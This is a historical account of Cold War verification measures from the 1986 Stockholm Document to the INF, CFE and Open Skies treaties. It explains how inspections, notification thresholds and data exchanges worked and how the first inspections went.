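Gorbachev had become party leader in March 1985. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, finds that Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West from the start but had no concrete plan, and that Soviet diplomacy changed little while Gromyko remained foreign minister. Gromyko's successor, Eduard Shevardnadze, had no diplomatic experience and relied more on his officials' views, which gave negotiators such as Grinevsky more freedom.

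Even then, Soviet practice lagged behind Gorbachev's speeches. By early 1986 he had suggested that the Soviet Union might accept on-site inspection in arms control. His negotiators in Stockholm replied that he had meant disarmament agreements, and that inspection was not "appropriate" for confidence-building. Barry predicted that spring, in written answers to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, that the Soviets would give way because they wanted the conference to continue and the West would not agree to any measures without inspection. He later said that an American veto at a CSCE meeting on human contacts in Bern had helped to convince the Soviets that he was prepared to leave without an agreement.

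According to Grinevsky, the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, decided on 26 June 1986 that the path to disarmament should begin at Stockholm. He sent a coded telegram from the conference suggesting a quota of two or three inspections a year on each state's territory.

This was an old idea. Grinevsky had taken part in the nuclear test ban talks that began in 1958, where the United States and Britain asked for up to 20 inspections a year in each country. The Soviet military and the KGB, the security service, insisted that national technical means were enough. But Khrushchev wanted an agreement, and Grinevsky writes that his secret instructions for the Paris summit of May 1960 allowed him to accept seven inspections, or even twelve. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Urals, and Khrushchev spent the summit protesting angrily about it.

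The Politburo took up the new proposal on 7 August 1986. Grinevsky told its members that a breakthrough was possible in Stockholm and that inspections would serve Soviet security. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that revealing the combat readiness of Soviet forces to the enemy was treason. Gorbachev cut him off, saying that political judgments and decisions were the Politburo's business. The members voted for two or three inspections a year.

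In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok places Akhromeyev in a group of senior officials who favoured arms talks, and considers the General Staff one of the dominant forces in that group. But at the Politburo, Akhromeyev objected to letting foreigners see how ready Soviet troops were. George Kistiakowsky had raised much the same worry about American forces with Eisenhower in 1958.

Grinevsky walked back to the foreign ministry still thinking about the accusation of treason. Soviet citizens of his age remembered when such an accusation led to a labour camp or a firing squad, and he resolved to make Akhromeyev take it back. He suggested to Shevardnadze that the marshal announce the decision himself, arguing that this would show the world that the military shared Gorbachev's "new thinking". Shevardnadze agreed and telephoned Gorbachev.

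Grinevsky's recollection is the only source for the details of this story, in which he is the hero. The printed version also dates the June meeting to 1968, evidently a slip. The broad outline is better supported, because Hotta also concludes that Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the negotiator in Stockholm worked together to overcome opposition from the KGB and the military. She also argues that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 was not the decisive factor behind the agreement.

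The Soviet leaders had a diplomatic motive as well. An American delegate told the Los Angeles Times that their main aim for the next CSCE review meeting, due to open in Vienna that autumn, was a European disarmament conference, and that they knew they would not get one without an agreement in Stockholm. This explains why they wanted a result by September, but not why earlier leaders, who had also wanted a disarmament conference, had refused to accept inspection to get it.

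Akhromeyev spoke in Stockholm on 29 August. He addressed the delegates in civilian clothes, as first deputy minister of defence, and then put on his uniform for a news conference. No chief of the Soviet General Staff had visited a Western country before. He said that the Soviet Union would accept inspections on its own territory, but set three conditions: there could be only two a year, the inspectors would have to fly in Soviet aircraft, and they could not inspect restricted military areas. (Grinevsky remembers the offer as "two or three".)

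### Three weeks of bargaining

The conference had to end by 19 September, so the delegates had three weeks to settle the terms. The hardest question was whose aircraft the inspectors would use. NATO had originally wanted inspectors to bring their own. Western diplomats feared that a host might supply a defective plane to thwart an inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). As a compromise, NATO proposed using aircraft from neutral countries, with one navigator from the host's air force and another from the inspecting state. It also asked for five inspections a year in each country.

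Eastern delegates rejected neutral aircraft. On 17 September, the *New York Times* reported that the Americans were prepared to accept Soviet planes. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the leak was damaging but probably had not decided the outcome, because the Eastern position had hardened a couple of days earlier. He thought the Eastern delegates planned to refuse to draft anything on neutral aircraft until time ran out.

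Under the final text, the two states choose the aircraft by mutual agreement, so the host can insist on its own. The inspectors gained some protection in return. They choose the flight path, speed and altitude within the area, and can ask to leave the planned route to look at something. One of them can check the navigation instruments at any time to confirm the plane is where the crew claims. The aircraft must give them a continuous view of the ground.

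The last major dispute was over how many troops an exercise had to involve before a state must give notice of it or invite observers. Soviet negotiators proposed a threshold of 18,000 troops for observers, and NATO proposed 6,000. They settled on 17,000, and the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reports that NATO also gave way on the threshold for notice. NATO's military advisers did not think these concessions would make much difference. Western experts expected the Warsaw Pact to give about 80 notices a year, with 10 to 15 of those exercises open to observers. The Pact had announced only nine large manoeuvres in the first three and a half years after Helsinki.

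The Soviets got their text on the non-use of force, though as a section of the document rather than a treaty. Western delegates then filled that section with their own themes, including human rights and terrorism. "We managed to steal the content of the document from them," said Barry, who noticed the Eastern delegates losing interest as the drafting went on. States promised to refrain from force against any other state, including their own allies. This contradicted the Brezhnev doctrine, the claimed Soviet right to intervene in other socialist countries, which Soviet leaders had used to justify invading Czechoslovakia. Barry was sceptical of such general promises and expected more from the numerical provisions.

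Governments did not have to give notice of independent naval exercises, or of independent air exercises of any size. But if a land exercise required notice and the government expected at least 200 aircraft sorties during it, not counting helicopters, the notice had to include them.

The main thing NATO failed to get was an exchange of information on forces in their normal locations, which would have given everyone a baseline and made it easier to see when a division had moved. Soviet negotiators would not even agree to identify the divisions taking part in an exercise, although Western governments had routinely done so since 1975. Notice of an exercise therefore has to give only the number and type of divisions.

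The negotiators also dropped the idea of a permanent body for consultations. Some NATO members had thought it would make inspection easier for the Soviets to accept, but their defence ministries worried that it might hamper the alliance in a crisis. Once the Soviets accepted inspection without it, even the neutral states lost interest.

In the early evening of 19 September, the delegates stopped the conference clock by common consent. They adopted the document on 22 September, which was still officially the 19th, and it took effect on 1 January 1987.

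Both alliances claimed credit for the agreement. Barry said it was built around Western proposals. Brychta, a lieutenant general writing in a Czechoslovak military journal, attributed it mainly to the Warsaw Pact's long effort to extend détente to military affairs (*K výsledkům a realizaci dokumentů stockholmské konference*, 1987). Barry is closer to the truth about the measures themselves, most of which NATO had proposed in January 1984. But more than two and a half years passed before a decision in Moscow made agreement possible. Grinevsky told reporters he was proud that his country had been "a leader in concessions to common sense and peace".

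### What states had to announce

The threshold of 13,000 troops, including support troops, or 300 tanks applies to land exercises under a single operational command. It covers only forces organised as a division or as two or more brigades or regiments. The tank figure covers armoured exercises with fewer than 13,000 troops. Barry thought the reference to divisions and brigades made the rule easier to verify, presumably because an inspector can recognise a division in the field more easily than count 13,000 soldiers.

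The threshold for amphibious landings and parachute drops is 3,000 troops. Norway had insisted on the rule for landings because of the large Soviet forces on the Kola Peninsula, near its northern border. Observers may attend landings and drops that involve 5,000 troops or more.

The document also covers troop transfers, which the Final Act had left to each government's discretion. States must announce the arrival of at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks from outside Europe, or their concentration within it, even if no exercise follows. Under these rules, an American deployment the size of Reforger 83, which involved 40,000 troops, would require notice whether officials called it a manoeuvre or a movement.

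The notices are much more detailed than before. Besides troop numbers for each country, a host must list its tanks, anti-tank missile launchers, larger artillery pieces and helicopters. It must also describe each phase of the exercise, with dates and map coordinates. The omissions in the notice of Zapad-81 would clearly violate these rules.

Each state also sends the others a calendar by 15 November, listing the following year's notifiable activities and a two-week period in which each will start. It may add others later, but these should be "as few as possible". The rules for the largest activities are stricter:

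- A state may not hold an activity with more than 40,000 troops unless it appears in that calendar.
- It may not hold one with more than 75,000 troops unless it told the others by 15 November two calendar years earlier.

How far ahead a government had to list an exercise under these rules depended on the date of the exercise, although summaries of the agreement often call them one-year and two-year rules. A government could list an exercise of 50,000 troops on 15 November and hold it in early January, less than seven weeks later. For an exercise of 80,000, the interval was between about 13 and 25 months.

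The longer interval would have mattered in the Polish crisis. To hold Zapad-81, with its roughly 100,000 troops, in September 1981, the Soviet Union would have had to announce it by 15 November 1979, nine months before the strikes that led to Solidarity. Soviet leaders could have held an exercise of that size if they had happened to plan it in time, but could not have arranged one in response to events without breaking the rules.

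### One inspection, from request to report

Barry considered inspection essential because it was the only means of verification open to all 35 states. The United States could photograph a Soviet training ground from space, but Sweden could not. If Swedish officials suspected an unannounced concentration of Soviet troops near the Baltic coast, they would need an inspection to check.

Suppose Sweden sends Moscow an inspection request at eight o'clock on a Monday morning. The request gives Sweden's reasons, the coordinates of the area, the team's preferred point of entry, and whether the team will work from the ground, from the air or both. The area must be one where notifiable activities take place, or where Sweden believes one is under way, and it can be no larger than an army-level exercise would need. Every other participating state receives a copy of the request.

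Under the Stockholm Document, the Soviet Union, like every other participating state, did not have to accept more than three inspections in a calendar year, or more than one from the same country. This left a loophole, because three allies could use up a state's quota in January by inspecting it themselves. The negotiators addressed this in a chairman's statement, which the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe printed with the document. It said that states would not use their membership of alliances to circumvent the purposes of the inspection system.

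If the quota is not exhausted, the Soviet Union has to agree, whatever its officials think of Sweden's reasons. Its reply is due by eight on Tuesday morning, and the team may enter the country by eight that evening. The Soviet Union then has to get the inspectors to the area without delay. They have 48 hours from when they reach it, so if they arrive at eight on Wednesday morning, they can stay until eight on Friday morning.

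Up to four inspectors take part and may split into two groups, for instance one in a helicopter and one on the road. They have diplomatic immunity and carry their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. The host provides cross-country vehicles, food, lodging and radio links between the two groups, and its officers accompany both groups. Within the 48 hours, the inspectors can return to any part of the area as often as they like.

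Inspectors can count the tanks in a field, but they have no access to the insides of vehicles, aircraft and ships, to military installations, or to sensitive points that are normally closed. Akhromeyev's condition about restricted areas therefore survived in a narrower form. Closed areas must be as few and as small as possible, and a host may not close a training ground to prevent an inspection.

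Inspections also covered foreign forces in the area, so teams could inspect Soviet units in East Germany and American units in West Germany. The United States and Canada lay outside the zone. Soviet leaders therefore opened their country to inspection as far as the Urals without gaining the right to inspect American territory.

Afterwards the Swedes write a report and send it to all the participating states. Barry saw only two remedies for non-compliance: other states could inspect, or they could treat their own obligations under the agreement as suspended.

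Members of the commission asked Barry whether 36 hours was too long, since Soviet troops might reach Budapest or Warsaw before the inspectors did. He replied that in Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1980–81, the Soviets had needed well over 36 hours to prepare a major move. He claimed only that inspection would help to deter an invasion, not that it would prevent one.

### A division 600 kilometres inside the border

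Suppose the Soviet army plans to exercise one division of 15,000 troops, starting on 1 June 1988. The training ground is 600 kilometres inside the Soviet border, roughly as far as Smolensk is from Poland.

Under the Helsinki Final Act, the Soviet government would not have had to give notice of the exercise, for two separate reasons. It is 10,000 troops below the threshold, and it is 350 kilometres east of the strip where the rules applied. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the Soviets had given no notice of Zapad-81, using the excuse that it took place outside the strip. But NATO reported in 1981 that they had given notice 21 days ahead, though it was incomplete. Barry may have confused an inadequate notice with a missing one.

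Under the Stockholm rules, Soviet officials must give notice of the exercise because it falls within the zone and its 15,000 troops exceed the threshold of 13,000. They must list it in the calendar due by 15 November 1987 and send a full notice by 20 April 1988. They do not have to invite observers, because that requirement starts at 17,000 troops. If they invite none, no foreign officer will see the division unless another state demands an inspection.

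Any of the other 34 states may inspect a Soviet exercise if it doubts that the Soviet Union is complying. For example, its analysts might believe that an exercise declared at 16,900 troops really involves 20,000, in which case the Soviets should have invited observers. Its inspectors could go to the area and make their own estimate. The right to inspect also covers exercises too small to require observers, so a host cannot keep everyone out by staying just below that threshold.

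A commander could avoid all of these duties, for example by holding two exercises of 12,000 troops under separate commands, each with fewer than 300 tanks. The neutral states had raised this problem at Belgrade, and the Stockholm negotiators did not fully solve it.

### Exercises called without warning

The document makes one exception to the 42-day rule, for notifiable activities "carried out without advance notice to the troops involved", meaning alerts in which soldiers learn of an exercise only when the order comes. In these cases the state notifies the others when the troops begin. It must invite observers only if the activity lasts more than 72 hours, and after that only while the number of troops remains at or above the observation threshold.

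Western governments had asked for the exemption that allowed surprise exercises to be held without advance notice. Barry gave it as an example of a loophole in the agreement, but explained that armies need to practise responding to a surprise attack and cannot do so properly if their governments have announced the date six weeks earlier.

If the division near Smolensk were put on alert without warning at dawn on 1 June, the Soviet notice would be due that day instead of on 20 April. The planned exercise would have been open to observers from the start because it involved 18,000 troops, but the alert would be closed to them for three days. Other states could still demand an inspection. Even if they sent the request as soon as the notice arrived, their team might not enter the country until the evening of 2 June, and a three-day alert would end on the morning of 4 June.

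The exception for surprise alerts has no upper limit on size. The rules on activities above 40,000 and 75,000 troops apply to those "subject to prior notification", and a government could argue that a surprise alert is not one of them. Foreign inspectors would find it hard to prove that an alert was not genuine, because they can count tanks but cannot establish when a regiment's officers first heard about the exercise. The condition concerns only what the troops knew, so the General Staff could plan an alert for months and still qualify, as Russia's later use of the exception showed.

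## From first inspections to binding treaties, 1987–1992

On 28 August 1987, four Americans began inspecting a Soviet exercise near Minsk, in the Byelorussian Military District. Six years earlier, Soviet officials had refused to tell Western diplomats how many troops were taking part in Zapad-81, an exercise that covered the same district. The 1987 inspection was the first under the Stockholm rules, which had taken effect eight months before.

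Robert Frowick, deputy head of the American delegation to the CSCE review meeting in Vienna, explained the inspection to the other delegations. The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Phase III and IV of the Vienna Review Meeting* (1988) reprints his statements. The exercise ran from 25 August to 1 September, and American officials had doubts about its size and scope. The team stayed exactly 48 hours and came back with almost a thousand photographs and a set of tape recordings from each inspector. The inspectors concluded that the exercise had the purpose given in the Soviet notice and involved considerably fewer troops than the notice stated.

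The delegate from neutral Sweden asked why the report had taken more than three weeks, and Frowick said that the team had needed time to sort its material and brief senior officials. The delegate from Switzerland, also neutral, asked what reasons a state should give for requesting an inspection. The United States had cited only the paragraph that allows inspection where compliance is in doubt, and Frowick maintained that doubt was the proper basis.

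### Eighteen inspections in two years

British inspectors visited a joint Soviet and East German exercise in September. Soviet inspectors made their first visit in the West on 5–7 October, to a Turkish and American exercise near Istanbul. The figures below come from SIPRI's (1989) count after the first two years.

| | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact activities in the annual calendar | 25 | 22 |
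| NATO activities in the annual calendar | 17 | 14 |
| Inspections by NATO states | 2 | 7 |
| Inspections by Warsaw Pact states | 3 | 6 |
| All inspections | 5 | 13 |

The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out five inspections. The two alliances carried out nine each, and each inspected one activity that the other had not announced. In December 1990 a British minister told Parliament that challenge inspection had become "a routine and regular part" of the Stockholm system (Hansard, 1990).

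In the first two years all 35 states together announced 86 activities, of which 35 were open to observers. Western experts had predicted in 1986 that the Warsaw Pact alone would announce about 80 a year. They may have overestimated how often the Pact exercised whole divisions, or its commanders may have begun to hold smaller exercises. The change from the Helsinki years was still large. In January 1987 the Los Angeles Times reported that the Pact had invited Western observers to nine manoeuvres that year, more than in the previous ten years together. Eight of its exercises turned out to be large enough to require observers, according to the British government's count in Hansard (1988). American observers saw an exercise on Soviet soil for the first time since 1978.

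Inspectors repeatedly made similar complaints. SIPRI lists late starts, weak radios, disputes over which areas were closed, and too little access to places or people to get a clear idea of a whole exercise. The radios were a problem because the host supplied them, and British inspectors in East Germany had trouble keeping in touch with one another. Joseph Schärli, who had taken part in the Stockholm negotiations, judged from the reports that states had wanted to apply the rules properly in all eighteen inspections. He also mentioned rumours that some inspections had not always been conducted in the spirit of the agreement.

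The sharpest dispute concerned Iron Forge, an American exercise in West Germany that Soviet inspectors visited on 28–30 October 1987. The notice listed 11,650 troops, but the inspectors found more in the area because other American units were practising at two permanent training grounds, Grafenwöhr and Hohenfels. In Vienna, the Soviet General Tatarnikov implied that the Americans might have deliberately given false figures. Colonel William Lofgren, the American delegation's military adviser, replied in December that between 3,500 and 4,200 American troops had been at Grafenwöhr and about 2,000 at Hohenfels, but that they were doing routine firing and equipment training. He said that most of those at Grafenwöhr came from a different division, and that the 268 from the exercising division were learning to use new equipment. The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe also printed his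 account.

If all these troops had counted as part of Iron Forge, the total would have passed 17,000, and the Americans would have had to invite observers. So the argument was about what counts as a single exercise, the same question the neutral states had raised at Belgrade. Lofgren's explanation is plausible, since armies use such training grounds all year round. But the inspectors could count soldiers more easily than they could establish who commanded them. SIPRI, which had seen eight of the eighteen reports, found no case in which an inspecting state charged that an activity contradicted its notice, though the Soviet remarks about Iron Forge came close.

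A second complaint concerned Certain Challenge, an exercise the US Army held in West Germany in September 1988. American officials had forecast 60,000 to 75,000 troops in December 1986 and about 97,000 in the calendar for 1988. The exercise involved 128,500, more than Western governments had estimated for Zapad-81. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia accused West Germany, as the host, of failing to forecast it two years ahead. The Americans and West Germans replied that only a state contributing more than 40,000 of its own troops had to forecast an exercise, and that the United States had done so. They were right about the text, but the forecast had been much too low. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had forecast only one activity above 40,000 troops by early 1989, and it then carried out that exercise with 21,000.

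In 1987, some neutral and non-aligned states gave less notice of exercises than the rules required, and no other state complained publicly. Austria announced an exercise three days before it began, and Yugoslavia announced one some weeks ahead instead of the required 42 days. All 35 states had the right to inspect, but in the first two years the members of the two alliances inspected only each other. The neutral and non-aligned states read the reports but neither carried out nor received any inspections.

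### The INF Treaty: missiles, lists and factory gates

On 8 December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which went much further than the Stockholm Document. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were, and never to build more. Unlike the Stockholm Document, it was binding in international law and needed the US Senate's consent. It took effect on 1 June 1988.

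The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and related sites. On 1 July 1988, American and Soviet teams set out to check the lists through baseline inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections* reports that each country could have 200 approved inspectors at any one time, along with 200 monitors for factory gates and 200 aircrew. It also records the first month's count, which Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, head of the new US On-Site Inspection Agency, gave to Soviet reporters. The Americans had completed about 50 baseline inspections and the Soviets 13, as there were many more sites to inspect in the Soviet Union.

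Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed. At Kapustin Yar, a Soviet test range, Lajoie stood inside a missile canister before the Soviets blew up three missiles. "Until then, I had only seen this weapon system from afar," he told the Los Angeles Times, in *A Changing Relationship*. Once a site had been cleared, inspectors could return to confirm that nothing remained. Each side could also demand short-notice inspections, up to 20 a year for the first three years and fewer a year for the next ten. Soviet inspectors first used this right on 27 September 1988, when ten of them landed at Rhein-Main Air Base in West Germany and only then announced why they had come, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base* (1988).

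These measures would not have been enough for a factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals. It had assembled the SS-20, the most important of the banned Soviet missiles, and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to the National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the two looked very similar from outside. They were easy to confuse in satellite images, and monthly visits would miss whatever left the plant in between. The treaty therefore let the Americans station up to 30 inspectors at the gate, where they could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes this as a 13-year mission, slightly more complicated for the Americans because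 the Soviet plant also made permitted missiles.

By the summer of 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. FAS notes that American inspectors observed each Soviet elimination. By a later FAS count, the Americans had carried out 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams. Inspectors had a much easier question to answer here than at Iron Forge, because no SS-20s were permitted and finding a single one would have proved a violation.

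### Seismometers in Kazakhstan and a shared nuclear test

Underground nuclear tests were harder to measure. In 1974 the superpowers had signed a treaty limiting each test to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT, and in 1976 a companion treaty applied the limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. The United States had ratified neither. Seismologists could estimate the size of a distant explosion from its shock waves through the ground, but the same explosion makes a stronger signal in hard rock than in soft. Without knowing the rock at the Soviet test site, American officials could not be sure whether a strong signal meant a violation.

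Scientists took the first step. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July, American seismologists were running instruments in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in August 1985, so the seismologists recorded earthquakes and background noise, which showed how well the local rock carried vibrations. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, their hosts did not let them record the explosions. The project still showed that foreign scientists could run sensitive equipment near a secret site without the host losing control of its secrets.

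The governments carried out the more demanding trial, the Joint Verification Experiment, in 1988. The United States set off a nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August with Soviet scientists present, and the Soviet Union set one off at Semipalatinsk on 14 September with American scientists present. Each side measured both explosions in two ways. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole close to the weapon. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from one end, and scientists use the rate at which it shortens to work out the speed of the shock and then the yield. The Soviets preferred seismic measurement, which works from far away and requires fewer foreigners at the shaft.

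Comparing the two sets of results helped each side calibrate its seismic readings for the other's test site. Officials could also try out practical arrangements, such as how to ship equipment in and take measurements without revealing the weapon's design. Negotiators then wrote new verification protocols for both treaties, providing for on-site measurements, inspections and seismic stations inside each country. The treaty on peaceful explosions, signed fourteen years earlier, took effect on 11 December 1990, according to a letter to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-backed negotiating forum in Geneva. The 150-kiloton treaty, signed sixteen years earlier, took effect the same day.

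### What the Vienna Documents added

Negotiations among all 35 CSCE states resumed in Vienna in March 1989 to build on the Stockholm measures. By the time the states finished their first document, in November 1990, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe and Germany had united. The Vienna Document of 1990 kept the Stockholm thresholds but added measures that apply when armies are not exercising. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) lists among them a yearly exchange of information on forces, military budgets and plans for major weapons.

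In January 1984 NATO had asked for information on forces, but it did not get this at Stockholm. Now every state had to describe its units, including their normal locations, personnel and main weapons, which gave analysts a baseline. Other states could check a unit in its barracks through an *evaluation visit*. Each state had to accept one visit a year for every 60 units it reported, up to 15 visits. The visitors spent a day at the base, where the commander briefed them and showed them personnel and equipment. Hansard (1997) lists the visits to Britain, including one by Russian officers to a brigade at Catterick on 22 April 1992 and one by Swedish officers to another brigade at Colchester that December.

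The 1990 document also covered military activity that fitted no category. If a state noticed unusual military movements outside normal peacetime locations, it could ask the government responsible for an explanation and expect a reply within 48 hours. If the reply was unsatisfactory, the state could call a meeting with that government or with all the participating states. Soviet officials had been free to ignore Western governments' questions during the Polish crisis of 1980–81, but under the new rules a refusal to answer would have broken a commitment. The states also set up a Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna and a direct communications network between capitals, another proposal that NATO had failed to get through at Stockholm.

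Senior officers explained their military doctrines to one another less formally, at a seminar in Vienna from 16 January to 5 February 1990. They discussed how doctrine related to the structure and activities of their forces. According to the text published by the OSCE, the discussions encouraged the states to plan a second seminar for the following spring.

The Vienna Document of March 1992 lowered the thresholds for notifying and observing exercises. States had to give notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, down from 13,000 or 300, and invite observers to those with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The document also limited each state to one exercise above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in any two years, and six a year above 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. These limits came close to the ceilings the neutral states had wanted at Stockholm. Western armies had once resisted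 such ceilings, but by 1992 there were far fewer troops in central Europe, and those armies no longer needed exercises the size of Certain Challenge.

### Ceilings on tanks and guns

The second negotiation in Vienna concerned the forces themselves. Gorbachev gave it a strong start at the United Nations in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw half its tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary without waiting for an agreement. Twenty months after the talks opened, on 19 November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris. (There had been 23 at the start, but East Germany no longer existed.)

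The treaty gave NATO and the former Warsaw Pact members equal ceilings in five categories of weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals, including 20,000 tanks for each group. The sufficiency rule, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* calls it, limited any single state to about a third of the total for both groups, which meant 13,300 tanks for the Soviet Union. Lower ceilings applied to parts of the area. In the innermost zone, which covered Germany, the Low Countries, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, each group could have only 7,500 tanks. Koulik and Kokoski explain that these ceilings were meant to keep both alliances from massing weapons near the border between them. The treaty did not limit troop numbers, though united Germany separately promised to keep its forces to 370,000.

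States had 40 months from the CFE Treaty's entry into force to get down to its ceilings, mostly by cutting up or otherwise destroying surplus equipment. Foreign inspectors could attend any of this work, with no quota on inspections. They could also visit declared military sites, where the host could not refuse them. The host could refuse inspections elsewhere, which the Stockholm Document had not allowed, but it then had to give reasonable assurance that it was keeping the treaty. Governments wanted this right because CFE inspectors could look into buildings as well as fields, and might see secrets that the treaty did not concern.

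A Russian inspection in Germany shows how the treaty limited a host's chance to prepare. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *First U.S. Escort Mission*, the team first chose a Canadian base at Lahr. The Canadian officers there kept the American escort out of their opening briefing because the base was under Canadian sovereignty. The next morning, before signing the report on Lahr, the Russians named their next site, an American airfield at Giebelstadt. Until then, the Americans there could not have known the team was coming.

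The first dispute began before the treaty was signed. On 18 November, delegates presented data on their forces and weapons at the Hofburg Palace in Vienna, leading to what FAS calls the treaty's first and most serious crisis. The Soviet army had moved thousands of tanks and other weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The number of inspections a state had to accept depended on how many units and sites it declared in Europe, so the move also reduced the number of visits NATO could make, as Brent Scowcroft, the American national security adviser, acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times (1990). Soviet commanders had also transferred three army divisions to the navy and argued that the divisions' weapons no longer counted. The other signatories rejected this argument, and the two sides did not settle the matter until June 1991.

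Moving the tanks behind the Urals before the signing broke no rule, and it did not restore the threat the treaty was meant to remove. Tanks there could not be used in a surprise attack on West Germany, and Scowcroft said any attempt to rebuild the old arsenals in Europe would be slow and conspicuous. The transfer to the navy was more troubling, because a government that could take weapons out of the count simply by reassigning them to another service could evade any ceiling.

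### Flights over the whole territory

In May 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal and extended it to the members of both alliances. The Soviet Union had refused the original proposal in 1955. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), who worked in the Soviet foreign ministry, write in *Verification* that Moscow feared the flights would help the United States aim its nuclear weapons more accurately, at a time when the United States had many more of them and might have destroyed the Soviet arsenal in a first strike. By 1989 both superpowers had been photographing each other from space for decades, and the Soviet Union had enough missiles to retaliate.

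The states signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, the day the next CSCE review meeting opened there. Harahan, in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, counts 27 nations. A state planning a flight gives at least 72 hours' notice, then submits a route that may cross any part of the host's territory, including military bases. The host may change the route only for flight safety. It may also insist on supplying the aircraft, as at Stockholm, but officials from both countries check the cameras and other sensors beforehand. The images are sharp enough to tell a tank from a truck, and any party can buy a copy. The treaty covered Siberia and North America, which the CSCE measures had always left out. The United States already had better pictures from its satellites, so the flights were most useful to smaller states.

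| Agreement | Limits | Checks and quotas | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No American or Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 for five years and 10 for five more; resident monitors at one factory in each country | 2,692 missiles destroyed by mid-1991 |
| Vienna Document 1990 | None on forces; Stockholm thresholds for notice and observers | Up to 3 inspections a year in each state; up to 15 evaluation visits | Yearly exchange of force data from 1991 |
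| Vienna Document 1992 | One activity above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in two years | As in 1990 | Notice from 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| CFE Treaty, 1990 | For each group: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft, 2,000 attack helicopters | Inspections each year equal to 10% of a state's declared units and facilities during the reductions, and 15% later; all destruction open to inspectors | More than 50,000 weapons destroyed or converted by the end of 1995 |
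| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | None on forces | Up to 42 flights a year over the United States, and 42 over Russia and Belarus together; fewer over smaller states | In force only from 2002 |

### How much came from Helsinki

The Vienna Documents came directly out of the Final Act. The same states negotiated them, under the mandate they had agreed at Madrid, and the 1990 text incorporates the Stockholm measures. The nuclear testing agreements came from bilateral talks and the work of scientists, and the CSCE contributed nothing to them. American seismologists were already working in Kazakhstan when the Politburo voted to accept inspection in the Stockholm talks. Open Skies began as an American proposal to the Warsaw Pact, and its negotiators met outside the CSCE.

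CFE was a compromise between the two approaches. In 1987 France wanted the talks to be part of the CSCE, while the United States wanted them to be independent. According to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, the allies agreed to hold the talks "within the framework of the CSCE" but keep them autonomous. The neutral states again had no seat, though the negotiators had to brief them at least twice in each session. The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers the INF Treaty a model for CFE, and CFE's data exchange, quotas and witnessed destruction resemble INF more than Stockholm.

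It is less clear whether Stockholm helped to produce the INF Treaty. SIPRI says that Stockholm's compulsory inspections set the precedent for those in later agreements, including INF. Lundin also calls Stockholm a breakthrough, but only in principle, because there were too few inspections to do much against surprise attack. He adds that military establishments in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had resisted inspection. In October 1986 the American negotiator Robert Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the first challenge inspections would help to develop a model for the "much more demanding task of monitoring arms control agreements".

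The dates only partly fit a progression from the Stockholm inspections to binding treaties. Negotiations on intermediate-range missiles had begun in 1981, and *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* stresses how Soviet planning and US and NATO planning influenced each other. Gorbachev had suggested inspection for disarmament agreements before he accepted it at Stockholm. When he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, states had carried out only five Stockholm inspections, the first just over three months earlier. Two days later, Lofgren still described those inspections as a possible precedent for "far-reaching arms control agreements in the future".

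Soviet doctrine also suggests that Moscow could accept inspection more easily under the INF Treaty than under the Stockholm Document. In the 1920s Soviet diplomats had proposed on-site inspection, while the American government refused to allow foreign inspectors. Kokeyev and Androsov describe how the Soviet position hardened after 1945 into a bias against inspection without disarmament. The INF Treaty largely met that objection because it destroyed missiles, whereas the Stockholm Document required no disarmament. When the Politburo accepted inspection at Stockholm in August 1986, it therefore gave up its old position in the case where the objection was strongest.

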